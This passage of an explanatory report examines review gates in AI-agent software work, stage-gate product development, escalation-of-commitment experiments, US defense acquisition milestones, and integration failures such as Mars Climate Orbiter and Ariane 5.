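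According to He and colleagues, other 2026 studies found that agent-written pull requests merge faster than human ones but are accepted less often. At this company, they took longer to merge than human ones and were accepted about as often. This may be because a public project can merge the easy changes at once and refuse the rest, while people inside a company usually have to work on a colleague's change until it can be merged.

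### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared their output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

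The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all generations of tools combined, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, developers produced about 17 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work that AI hasn't sped up, including review. They fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into a product. In this model, more code alone can raise the number of releases only up to a limit.

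However, the study did not measure review time. Much of the drop in the gain, from 17 times as many lines to 2.8 times as many commits, happens before a reviewer sees anything, and may partly reflect the wordiness of AI-written code. The gain then falls from 2.5 times as many pull requests opened to 1.3 times as many releases published. Review happens between those two steps, but so do testing, packaging and deciding that a version is ready. A developer can also put more changes into each release without releasing more often. Hiring more reviewers might therefore speed up releases much less than these figures suggest.

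## Go or stop decisions at gates: evidence from product development

A code reviewer judges whether a change is right, but a manager at a gate also considers whether the whole project is still worth funding, and may stop it. Software records contain little about that decision, but manufacturers have made it about new products for decades, and researchers have studied how well they do it.

### How a stage-gate system works

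The stage-gate system is the dominant way to organise product development, according to *The Practice of Project Management in Product Development*. Cooper's *Stage-gate systems* (1990) presented it as a new tool for managing new products. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, from the Product Development and Management Association, traces it to the 1980s, when companies often knew little about their markets, had no clear criteria for stopping a project and ran too many projects at once. With gates, a company commits a little money at first and increases the amount at each later stage as it learns more.

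*Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process* (Schmidt, 1996) describes a version of the product development process with five stages and a gate before each. During a stage, people from marketing, engineering, manufacturing and finance work on the product at the same time. They bring their deliverables, such as a market study or a tested prototype, to the next gate. The gatekeepers, usually senior managers who control the money and staff for the next stage, compare the deliverables with the exit criteria. They choose "go", "kill", "hold" or "recycle". A "recycle" decision sends the team back to redo the stage it just finished.

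Suppose a car-parts company wants to develop a cheaper airbag sensor. At the first gate, the gatekeepers have only a one-page proposal, so they let two people spend a month on it. The early estimates of demand look good, and at the second gate the gatekeepers pay for a full business case. The business case meets the criteria at the third gate, but another project is using the only test laboratory. The gatekeepers put the project on hold for two months and then fund the sensor's development. At the fourth gate, they learn that the prototype fails in extreme cold, and they recycle the project. The team fixes the fault, passes the gate and tests the sensor with customers.

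Before the fifth gate, a competitor cuts its prices. The sensor works, but the company now expects to earn only $10 million from it, and the launch would cost $12 million. The gatekeepers kill it, although the company has already spent $3.7 million. They are right to do so. If $R$ is the income the company still expects, $C$ is the cost it has yet to pay and $S$ is what it could recover by stopping now, it should continue only if

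$$R - C > S$$

The $3.7 million isn't in the formula because the company can't get it back either way. Launching would raise the total loss to $5.7 million.

### Whether companies with gates do better

Much of the favourable evidence comes from people who promote the system. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, Cooper describes it as proven and consistently profitable. In *New product processes at leading industrial firms*, Cooper and Kleinschmidt reported results from such processes at IBM, 3M, GM, Northern Telecom and Emerson Electric. All five were leading companies, so their results don't show how many others adopted gates and did badly. *Structuring and managing the new product development process*, a review of how the system evolved, also credits structured processes with a higher success rate, but it cites Cooper for this.

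*Understanding antecedents of new product development speed* pooled the results of earlier studies on 17 factors that might affect how fast companies develop products. Features of the process and the team were linked to speed more consistently than the company's strategy or the type of project. This finding isn't specific to gates, because a process has many other features, and fast development doesn't guarantee that a product will sell. *Modified stage-gate(r) regimes in new product development* drew on 72 engineering managers in the car industry. It found that companies adapted their formal process to make it more efficient without giving up much novelty in their products.

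The effect of gates is hard to isolate even with a large survey, because companies that run them well tend to do other things well too. Cooper's *Best Practices in the Idea‐to‐Launch* lists other causes of success, including a distinctive product, early research, enough staff and money, and a team drawn from several departments. Cooper's *Winning at new products*, which reports a study of high-performing companies, adds strategy and company culture. A company with these strengths will probably also hold orderly gate meetings, so a survey would show companies with gates doing better even if the meetings achieved nothing. Researchers can adjust for the strengths they measure, but good management is hard to measure. A stronger test would be to introduce gates in randomly chosen divisions of a company before the others.

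Product failure rates don't suggest that gates have a large effect, because failures have not become noticeably rarer since gates spread. Schmidt cites a survey by the consultancy Booz, Allen and Hamilton in which 35% of new products failed between 1976 and 1981. In a later survey, which PDMA sponsored, 42% failed between 1985 and 1989. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, still puts the rate at over 40%. However, the surveys covered different companies and may have defined failure differently, and gates may have helped while other conditions got worse. The median number of products each company launched also rose from five to twelve between the first two surveys.

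These rates also leave out the products that companies killed before launch. *New product success factors* compared 123 successful products, 80 failures and 47 killed products. Killed products made up only 19% of this sample, although most new product projects are killed, according to the study. Because nobody knows what a killed product would have earned, a company can count the bad products that got through its gates but not the good ones it stopped. Stopping good products is a particular worry when the products are novel.

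The number of reviews is also hard to link to results. *Past the Tipping Point* (2001) describes a project that still had serious design flaws a few months before launch, so senior managers began reviewing it every week. In a survey, the project would seem to have done badly despite many reviews, or even because of them, although the trouble came first. A fairer comparison would use the number of reviews each company planned before anyone knew how the project would go.

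### Why managers let failing projects continue

Experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly. Most test for escalation of commitment, in which people continue a course of action despite bad news about it.

Schmidt asked 285 executive MBA students, with an average of seven years' work experience, to manage a new car sensor at a fictional company. Top management required a market share of at least 30% and a profit. Everyone received the same figures at three decision points, and the figures got worse each time.

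| | First decision | Second decision | Third decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 28% (forecast) | 24% (forecast) | 19% (actual) |
| Annual profit | $2.2 million | $0.7 million | Loss of $1.5 million |
| Already spent | $0.5 million | $3.7 million | $15.7 million |
| Cost to continue | $3.2 million | $12 million | $0.25 million |

About 77% chose to continue at the first decision and 36% at the second. Continuing at the first decision is easy to defend, since early forecasts are rough and 28% is close to 30%. Spending $12 million to launch a product with a forecast share of 24% and little profit is harder to justify. Still, the second gate would have stopped many projects that the first let through.

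Schmidt varied three other things, including who had picked the sensor and how innovative it was. Half the participants had picked it themselves, and 84% of them continued at the first decision, against 69% of those who had inherited it from a predecessor. More people continued with a highly innovative sensor than with a minor improvement, by 82% to 72% at the first decision and 43% to 30% at the second. These effects were modest. Responsibility for the choice explained about 4% of the variation in willingness to pay for the next stage at the first decision, and innovativeness explained about 2% at the second. Neither had a significant effect by the third.

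Schmidt also told half the participants that their figures came from reputable research firms, and the other half that the figures came from a sales force whose past information had been very inaccurate. Participants rated the sales force as much less credible, but the two groups were about equally likely to continue the project.

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) gave senior executives a similar problem and found that they too had a strong bias towards keeping a failing product. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) later reported in *Stuck in the Past* that between 45% and 100% of those executives continued, depending on the condition. When the researchers gave the same financial information to 20 academic experts, all 20 chose to stop.

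Biyalogorsky and colleagues then investigated why people continue. They gave 142 MBA students and mid-level managers a case about a company that makes valves for trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch a new valve, with a promotion likely if it succeeded. Others only gave anonymous opinions and then worked on something else. In the case, two years later, the valve had a much smaller market share than expected because of a production fault that nobody could fix. The valve's expected future income was now less than the guaranteed price for the equipment, so the company should have sold the equipment. The researchers excluded people who had opposed the launch or whose forecasts implied that they would have. Of the remaining 130, 68 (52%) kept the valve.

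People who had liked the valve at the start read the new figures too favourably. They also tended to give market share less weight once it turned out badly, although nothing in the case suggested it had become less important. This happened whether or not they had made the launch decision. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that mistaken beliefs, rather than a need to justify an earlier choice, cause escalation.

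The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weaker. People who had launched the valve had about 2.3 times the odds of keeping it. When the researchers adjusted for what each person now believed about the valve, the figure fell only to 2.2 but was no longer statistically significant. Responsibility may also matter, but the study was too small to tell. It does give good evidence that people can stick with a failing project merely because they once thought well of it.

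*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) found little sign of escalation among 365 people in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. The comparisons tested whether people would rather reinvest in projects doing poorly than in those doing well. Someone could show no such preference and still be too slow to stop a bad project, so the results don't directly conflict with experiments that did find escalation. But they are a reason not to assume that every gatekeeper has this bias.

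### When the team doesn't know it is in trouble

Everyone in the experiments received clear figures, whereas real gatekeepers depend on a team that may not know how badly its project is going. Van Oorschot, Akkermans and Sengupta (2013), in *Anatomy of a decision trap in complex new product development projects*, followed one company's failed attempt to develop a product in the semiconductor industry. They concluded that several "information filters" blurred the team's view of its own performance. The team repeatedly gave its current stage more time by taking time from later stages, and each decision made success a little less likely.

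A hypothetical schedule shows how this can get past a gate. The sensor team has 40 weeks and has set aside the last 12 for testing. It falls a week behind in each of the first six months and takes each lost week from testing. Every monthly report gives the original launch date and mentions only a one-week delay, which the team has already absorbed. By the end of the sixth month, half the testing time is gone. The gatekeepers would have noticed sooner if each report had also included the number of testing weeks left.

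BI Leadership Magazine (2014) similarly concludes from the study that managers should watch how the effects of setbacks accumulate, as well as the net change in each period. It also recommends solving problems while they are small, because repeated quick fixes make the project's true state harder to see. The study covers one failed project, so it can't establish how common this pattern is or whether successful teams also borrow time from later stages.

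### Whether the remedies work

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways to help executives stop. Neither better information nor a stopping rule that the executives wrote themselves at launch helped much. Biyalogorsky and colleagues note that some people ignored the rule they had written. Committing people in advance to a rule that someone else had set worked better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still, but no remedy entirely removed the bias toward continuing.

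Liang later found that a stopping rule can backfire. In two experiments with MBA students, based on the same valve company, some participants learned that the product needed a minimum market share, which it then narrowly missed. Its share was 23.75% against a minimum of 25% in the first experiment, and 9.5% against a minimum of 10% in the second. The table gives the share of participants who continued.

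| | No rule, first experiment | Rule, first experiment | No rule, second experiment | Rule, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched the product themselves | 67% | 77% | 60% | 65% |
| Took over after the launch | 35% | 69% | 25% | 56% |

The people who took over were far more willing to stop than those who had launched the product, but most of that advantage disappeared when there was a rule. Liang attributes this to the minimum becoming a target. A product at 23.75% looks like a failure compared with the company's original hopes but nearly successful compared with a minimum of 25%.

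The first experiment is stronger. The percentages and test statistics in the second fit only a sample of 94 people, although 121 should have remained after Liang excluded those who opposed the launch. In both experiments, the product only narrowly missed the minimum, and participants could continue anyway. Liang still recommends stopping rules, with training for the people who apply them. A rule would probably work better if missing the minimum automatically ended the funding, or if someone outside the project had to approve any exception.

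Companies may rarely use such rules. Liang cites a 2014 study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no team reported using one. Bringing in a new decision-maker has somewhat broader support. Biyalogorsky and colleagues cite a study of commercial lending in which changing the person in charge of a loan reduced escalation but didn't eliminate it. They also suggest that decision-makers write down how they might be wrong, but warn that this may not help people whose first impression didn't come from careful analysis.

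Cooper's own revisions instead proposed more flexible stages and "fuzzy gates", because by Cooper's account stage-gate processes had become too slow and bureaucratic. At a fuzzy gate, the decision can depend on the situation and come with conditions. For example, gatekeepers might let the sensor team order factory equipment while a last safety test is still running. This saves time if the test goes well. But it also creates the kind of near-pass that Liang's participants found hard to refuse, and the company will have spent more by the time the result arrives.

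Companies can avoid some of this conflict by combining gates with agile development, in which a team works in short cycles and shows people a working version after each one. The team gets frequent corrections within a stage, while a strict gate still controls the next large payment. The team has less reason to hide problems because the reviews within a stage don't decide whether the project survives.

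### What carries over to agents

None of these experiments involved AI agents, and the amount of money at stake in an agent's task is very different. At the billing example's prices of $10 an agent-hour and $100 an expert-hour, the company has spent $1,200 on the agent after six stages. The next stage will cost $200, the same as a two-hour review. Paying for a review just to decide whether to fund that stage would make no sense, because the company could run the stage for the same price and see the result. Most reviews of an agent's work therefore have to be justified by the corrections they produce.

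Mistakes during migration and deployment reach customers. These stages resemble the $12 million launch in Schmidt's experiment, so a strict gate makes more sense before them than before the pricing code.

Stopping an agent may not be much easier when it costs little to run. An owner who has spent only $1,200 may still have promised customers a launch date. Biyalogorsky and colleagues also found that an earlier good opinion can lead people to misread bad news, even if they didn't make the original decision. An engineer who approved the billing service's architecture might therefore treat repeated failures in stages 4 to 6 as separate bugs when the architecture is causing them.

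A new reviewer would be less attached to the design but would need time to understand it. Reading the output of the first five stages would take about five hours at the speed used in the earlier cost model, on top of a two-hour review of stage 6. The new decision-makers in the experiments had a much easier job because they were given the relevant figures. A company could reserve new reviewers for the one or two most expensive decisions.

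Agents make it easy to enforce a stopping rule. If the exit criteria require all 140 tests to pass and only 138 do, software can block the next stage without asking anyone. A person who could waive the rule might decide that 138 was close enough, much as Liang's participants did. The company would still need a way to handle a faulty test, but someone other than the task's owner could approve the exception.

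The owner should also protect the time for system testing. An agent with a fixed budget of 200 hours could use up the testing time by spending longer on earlier stages, as the semiconductor team did. Reserving 20 hours for stage 9 would prevent this and make an overrun visible as soon as it happened.

Schmidt's finding about unreliable sources may be the most worrying for agent reviews, because reviewers often rely on the agent's own summary. Participants knew the sales force had been wrong before, yet this made no detectable difference to their decisions. If reviewers behave the same way, warning them that the agent's summaries sometimes contain mistakes will have little effect. It would be safer to have the reviewer check a few of the summary's claims against the work itself before deciding.

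## Defense programs that passed milestones while immature

The next stage of a weapons program can cost billions of dollars, so the gate before it should justify far more review than a gate in an agent's task. The US Department of Defense (DOD) has run such gates for decades, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reports how the programs that passed turned out. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of DOD's most expensive programs, on which DOD expects to spend more than $2.4 trillion. During that audit, three programs reported that they were ending or probably would, after five to 13 years of development.

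### What Milestones A, B and C authorize

A major weapons program traditionally passes three main milestones. The milestone decision authority, a senior official in the Defense Department or in the military service buying the weapon, decides whether the program passes each one.

| Milestone | What approval authorizes | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | Work on the riskiest technologies, often with prototypes | An acquisition strategy, an early cost estimate and draft requirements |
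| B | Full development of the weapon | Firm requirements, a funded plan and technology that has worked in realistic tests |
| C | Production, usually in small numbers at first | Test results, a stable design and a factory that can build it |

Milestone B usually matters most because it sets the cost, schedule and performance targets that Congress will use to judge the program, and it commits the department to large contracts.

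The evidence includes a technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9 for how thoroughly engineers have proved a technology. At level 4, its basic components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions that imitate real use, and at level 7 it works in the real setting. At level 9, the technology has worked on actual missions.

To assign the levels, the program first lists its critical technologies, the new ones that the weapon depends on. Engineers then compare the test evidence for each technology with the definitions. Suppose a missile needs a new heat shield. A sample that has withstood a furnace test might score 5, and a successful flight on a prototype missile might raise the score to 7. DOD has traditionally accepted level 6 at Milestone B. GAO counts a technology as mature only at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites, because they are hard to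 test in space.

The scores are reliable only if a program has correctly listed its critical technologies. Since 2018, 11 programs on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition have started without identifying any. One of them, the Army's XM30 infantry vehicle, identified its critical technologies seven years after joining that route, and several turned out to be immature.

### Whether immaturity causes delay

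GAO has long argued that a program should know certain things, which it called "knowledge points", before it commits more money. The technologies should be mature enough to meet the requirements by the start of development, the design should be stable by the middle of development, and the factory should be able to build the weapon reliably by the start of production. Slides on an earlier edition of GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* describe these traditional practices as suited to hardware that a program develops in a fixed sequence. GAO now also recommends repeated cycles of design and testing for products that combine hardware and software.

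Middle-tier defense programs skip the usual milestones and are supposed to finish within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 entered with immature technologies, some at readiness level 3 or 4. Nine programs entered with several immature technologies, and GAO found they had made limited progress in maturing them. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter entered with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years.

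That contrast doesn't show that immaturity caused the delays. The F-15EX is an updated version of an aircraft that has flown since the 1970s, so its development would probably have been quick under any rules. An ambitious program is likely to have both immature technology and a long schedule, and the schedule might be long because of the ambition rather than because the program started too early. A fairer test would compare equally ambitious programs that started at different levels of maturity.

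A reviewer can still use a low score to predict trouble, whatever the cause. But the reviewer can't judge from the score alone whether waiting would save time. Maturing a heat shield in a separate project also takes years, so the missile might not arrive any sooner. Waiting may save money, because the department doesn't have to pay a whole development team while it waits for one component.

### Sentinel and the old silos

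Sentinel, the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III, a nuclear missile launched from underground silos, started full development in September 2020. The plan assumed that the Air Force could reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure. Later analysis showed that much of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade, according to *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026).

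In January 2024, Sentinel's cost per missile broke the "critical" limit in the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which is a rise of at least 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. DOD then had to review the program and either end it or certify that it should continue. Losey (2026) reports in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* that DOD certified the program in July 2024 but withdrew its Milestone B approval because of the review.

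The Air Force decided in spring 2025 to build new silos, and it now plans 450 of them. In October 2026 it began a supplement to an environmental review completed in 2023, partly because up to 120 silos may go on land it doesn't own. So one mistaken assumption had undermined two separate approvals. The switch to Sentinel also involves replacing more than 600 facilities in five states (Scanlon, 2026, *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks*).

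Officials blame the overruns on this construction, not the missile. That seems right about the cost, but GAO also describes other immature work. More than five years after development started, only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature. Several missile components had problems in ground tests. The contractor had finished about 18% of the software code, a figure that had barely changed since late 2024 because the team had gone back to work on the software's requirements.

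The next visible milestone, the first flight, will also test less of the system than originally planned. It was going to launch from a silo, but the program now plans to launch the first five flights from a pad above ground, starting in 2027. The first silo launch is due in mid-2030. Testing a simpler launch sooner is a sensible way to learn about the missile, but someone who saw only that the first flight had moved from March 2028 to 2027 could conclude that the whole system was ahead of schedule.

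By September 2026, the Sentinel program had stacked a missile without live propellant or a warhead (Stassis 2026, *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing*). The Air Force was aiming to get a new Milestone B decision by the end of 2026 and to field the first missiles in the early 2030s. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reports that the new cost figures were not yet ready.

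### The Constellation frigate

The Navy based its Constellation class on an Italian frigate because adapting a proven ship seemed less risky than designing a new one. In April 2020 it awarded a contract for the first ship, with options for nine more. In all, it planned to buy up to 20 frigates for over $22 billion.

Construction of the first ship began in 2022, before the design was finished. Navy officials later said that adapting the Italian design to American requirements took more effort than they had expected. Each change could affect the ship's weight, and added weight might reduce its speed and range. In May 2024, GAO reported that the first ship would be three years late and that starting construction early had jeopardized the benefit of using an existing design.

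The Navy kept approving further work. According to program officials, it confirmed in May 2025 that the design was mature and in June that the program was ready to increase production. In July the shipbuilder, Fincantieri, reported that the ship was over 1,100 metric tons heavier than first estimated, an increase equal to about 14% of its weight limit at the time. In September, more than three years into construction, the functional design (the layout of systems such as piping and power) was still only 87% complete. GAO reported that the weight savings under study included removing backup systems and reducing firefighting equipment.

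The Navy had committed over $3.4 billion to building six Constellation frigates before it finished the basic and functional design. In November 2025 it cut the program from 20 ships to two. The lead ship was about 12% complete. According to Wilson (2025), in *Navy announces 'strategic shift' away from Constellation frigate*, the Navy canceled four ships that were already under contract but that Fincantieri had not begun building.

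Navy Secretary John Phelan justified the decision by saying that the frigate had 60% of a destroyer's capability at 80% of the cost. GAO calls the outcome a predictable result of a flawed plan. These explanations can both be true, since the design problems helped make the frigate poor value for money.

The two remaining ships were still under review in March 2026, when the Navy told Fincantieri to pause ordering material for them. By September, Trevithick (2026) described the class as cancelled in *Shipbuilder Behind Failed Constellation Class Wants Back Into The U.S. Navy Frigate*. The Navy plans to base its next frigate on a Coast Guard ship and says the hull will not change. The Constellation also began as a modified existing ship, so it would be useful to check at the next gate how many changes the Navy has already accepted.

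### A headset without a final test

The Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System is a helmet-mounted display that shows soldiers maps, sensor images and other information. Microsoft began developing it on the middle tier in 2018. When soldiers used the first version under realistic conditions in operational testing, they gave it poor reviews. The program produced it anyway, then produced a second version without an operational test.

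In an Army evaluation, soldiers found the headsets difficult to wear and no better than the equipment they already had. The Army has nearly 10,000 of them in storage and will not issue any. It also will not produce a third version that was supposed to fix the problems. It plans to use 400 units to inform a new design. In April 2025, it approved the transfer of the contract to the defense company Anduril.

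On its scorecard, GAO gave the program full marks for collecting user feedback, both at the start and in the latest assessment. A reviewer who checked only whether soldiers had been consulted would have passed the program, but GAO concluded that it had failed to use their feedback adequately in its later designs.

### Why the programs got through

The cases involve different failures, which call for different remedies.

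The second headset had no operational test, and the frigate had no finished design when construction began. Missing evidence is the easiest failure to prevent in an agent's task, because software can block the billing service's migration until a trial run on copied customer records has produced results.

In other cases, officials had the evidence and went ahead. The Army knew what soldiers thought of the first headset, and the Navy continued with the frigate after GAO's warning in 2024. More documents probably would not have helped, but a new decision-maker might have, as in the experiments on escalation of commitment.

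Sentinel shows how a program can measure the wrong things. Technology readiness levels apply to new technologies, not to silos from the 1960s, so a program could score well on every critical technology and still depend on silos that it can't reuse. Similarly, the billing agent might produce a sound architecture on the assumption that the company's old database holds a valid tax number for every customer. The agent could list that assumption and, with little effort, check a hundred records before the review. The owner should also record which approvals depend on the assumption, so that reviewers know what to reopen if it proves false.

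High scores for separate parts also don't rule out integration errors, which have caused spacecraft to fail even though each component had passed its own checks.

Pressure to keep a program alive is harder to prove, because official documents rarely record it as a reason. One sign of it is that after cutting the frigate, the Navy planned to spend $2 billion on other work and training for the same shipyard. That may be a reasonable way to preserve skilled jobs, but a shipyard's need for work can also make it harder to cancel a bad design.

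Pressure to keep a delivery date is easier to see. GAO found eight programs that had delayed tests or production decisions in the past year without officially adding a similar delay to the date when the weapon would first be ready for use. The Long Range Standoff, a nuclear-capable cruise missile, had made nine test flights since October 2024 and had 27 left to make before September 2027. From early 2026, it would need to fly more than twice as often as before. The semiconductor team in the previous section took time from later stages in much the same way.

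Building before the design is ready saves time if the design changes little. If it changes a lot, the loss depends on what the team has to redo. A shipyard has to cut steel again, while the billing agent would only have to repeat a 20-hour stage, at a cost of $200. The owner can therefore often let the agent keep working during a review, except when the next step is migration or deployment.

### Whether lighter reviews would work better

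Critics of the milestone system argue that its reviews add delay without producing better weapons. Among DOD's major programs, the 43 that have delivered a first usable capability took an average of 11 years, and 17 that have not yet done so are expected to take more than 12. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in June 2026, describes waste in weapons buying as a systemic loss of billions of dollars and decades, not just overpriced parts.

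GAO agrees with part of the criticism. It objects that programs fix their requirements years in advance, develop hardware and software separately, and then measure progress against the original plan. A program can therefore meet every requirement and still deliver an obsolete weapon. Stricter reviews against the same requirements would make this problem worse.

Procedure can also delay work that is technically ready. The Navy reached its full-rate production decision on one radar jammer four months late, mainly because closing out the operational tests took longer than expected. Officials said the delay had little effect because the Navy had already approved a larger initial batch to keep the factory busy. A second jammer program spent almost four years on legal challenges to its contract. That delay was far more serious, but cutting milestone reviews would not have shortened it.

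The middle tier was meant to be fast, but removing reviews wasn't enough. GAO found programs that finished their time on it without anything troops could use, and the headset is the clearest example. GAO attributes much of the problem to technology that was immature at the start, although the lighter process also attracted programs that might have struggled under the older one. In July 2026, GAO recommended that such programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and DOD agreed.

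The department had already begun wider reforms. A presidential order in April 2025 called for faster and more flexible buying. In November 2025, DOD published an Acquisition Transformation Strategy, under which it would manage related weapons as a portfolio instead of one program at a time and use plans for maturing technology to oversee the middle tier. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 made further changes, including a requirement to test ideas directly with the people who will use the weapons.

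One proposal in the strategy would let readiness assessments during rapid prototyping check only whether the parts work together. This could expose problems that separate scores for each part miss. But the approach depends on the parts being ready, and 18 of 40 middle-tier programs began with parts that were not. Assessors should therefore skip the individual technologies only if someone has already tested them.

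GAO prefers that programs instead start with a minimum viable product, the smallest version useful enough to put into service. The team then improves it in cycles, and managers repeatedly decide whether the results justify more money. At these gates, managers judge something people have used instead of a prediction about a finished weapon. An agent could do this much more cheaply than a shipyard. The billing company could ask for a service that produces correct invoices for a few test customers on one price plan, and review that before paying for the rest.

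It is too early to know whether the reforms will shorten the 12-year average. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, released on December 3, 2026, compared the military services' plans with the practices of leading companies and found they matched only partly. The plans gave more people a say in decisions, but they didn't fully adopt repeated development cycles or let portfolio managers make trade-offs between programs. GAO attributes this partly to the services' reluctance to give those managers full authority, and partly to the difficulty of joining separate processes for setting requirements, budgeting and buying. Without that authority, a manager who finds that a weapon is no longer worth its cost could be unable to move the money elsewhere.

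## Errors that arise between separately approved stages

More mature parts would have helped many of the defense programs, but parts that each meet their exit criteria can still fail when combined, as the metering and invoicing code did in the billing example. The table lists five more invented ways the billing service could fail like this.

| Source of the error | One stage | Another stage | Result |
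|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched units | Pricing records charges in cents | Payments reads them as dollars | A customer who owes $40 pays $4,000 |
| Unstated assumption | The data model stores one address per customer | Invoicing uses that address to set the tax | A customer with offices in two states pays the wrong tax |
| Changed requirement | Invoicing follows the refund rule from stage 1 | Payments follows a rule that finance adopted after stage 6 | Invoices and refunds disagree |
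| Shared resource | Metering writes to the database all night | Invoicing reads the whole database at month end | Each is fast enough alone, but together they overload the database |
| Timing | Metering finishes recording the day's usage at 12:10 a.m. | Invoicing closes the month at midnight | The last usage of the month is missing |

Investigators have described two real failures of this kind in enough detail to trace which checks missed the fault, and why.

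### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA launched Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998. Lockheed Martin engineers in Denver operated the spacecraft, and navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) calculated its course. The spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to remove momentum that had built up in its flywheels. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course, so a program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

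According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the thruster data file required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program that produced the file used pound-seconds. A pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft should have passed 226 km above Mars on September 23, 1999. Later estimates put it at 57 km, well below the 80 km at which it might have survived.

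A change of plan made the error worse. Engineers had intended to flip the spacecraft once a day to cancel the effect of sunlight on its lopsided solar array. They dropped the flip after a study found it unnecessary, but nobody told the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and each firing added to the error.

The navigators who flew the mission had joined shortly before launch and had not attended the main design reviews. Testing should still have caught the fault, since the specification named the unit, but the developers did not use the specification properly in their tests. The investigators also found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end.

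The error could also have been caught during the flight. Formatting errors kept the navigators from using the files for four months. They started using them in April 1999 and could tell within a week that something was wrong, but they raised it by email instead of filing a formal problem report. Most of each push was at right angles to the line of sight from Earth, so they couldn't measure it directly. The spacecraft was also calculating the pushes itself, in the correct unit, and sending the results to Earth, but the navigators didn't learn this until long after launch.

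They consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancy four days after the loss, and the wrong unit was discovered two days later. The search might have taken longer in April, when nobody suspected a serious fault, but the teams would have had five months to complete it. In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter team finds likely cause of loss*, the laboratory's director called the mistake a "simple error" that they had failed to recognize and correct.

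### Ariane 5 flight 501

On June 4, 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. The system's design was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

Part of Ariane 5's software aligned the sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software. The function converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number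 became too large to convert.

The unit then shut itself down, as its specification required after any such fault. The designers had expected random hardware failures, which a backup unit could cover. But the backup ran the same software and had failed a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swiveled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened.

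| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | Engineers found seven variables at risk of this fault but protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They believed the other three could not grow too large. |
| Specification | The project partners agreed to leave out Ariane 5's trajectory. |
| Equipment tests | The supplier tested the unit rigorously against its specification, so not against the new trajectory. |
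| System simulation | Engineers used a software imitation of the unit, partly because they considered the real one fully qualified. |
| Outside review | The source code did not explain why three variables had no protection, so outsiders were unlikely to question it. |

The system simulation relied on the equipment tests, which relied on the specification. The investigators accepted that the engineers had valid technical reasons for leaving the real unit out of the simulation and that reviews had dealt with thousands of other problems. But after the accident, a simulation that combined the unit's software with the real trajectory reproduced the failure.

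The two accidents call for different checks. The orbiter's file violated its specification, so comparing the two would have revealed the error. The same comparison would have found nothing wrong with Ariane's unit, which did what its specification required. In that case, someone needed to check whether the specification still suited the new rocket.

### How common integration errors are

Spectacular accidents don't show how often such errors occur. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) cites two earlier studies with very different results. Basili and Perricone found that interface faults were the largest class in a medium-sized system, at 39%, while Perry and Evangelist put them at 68% in a large real-time system. The share depends heavily on the definition, since some researchers count only faults in the connection itself and others include any misunderstanding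 about another part of the system.

Perry and Stieg also surveyed programmers about faults in one release of an AT&T system of more than a million lines. Testers found the faults after colleagues had formally reviewed the designs and the code. Seven of the survey's 22 fault types, including unexpected dependencies and badly structured interfaces, clearly involve other parts of the system. These seven types account for about 33% of the design and coding faults. Adding race conditions (faults in the timing of access to shared data) and misused building blocks brings the total to about 40%. The programmers answered from memory, up to nine months after a fault was repaired, and about a third of the questionnaires were not returned.

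Faults from unexpected dependencies were easy to find but slow to fix. Testers could reproduce 78% of them at will, but 38% took at least six days to repair, compared with 4% of simple logic faults.

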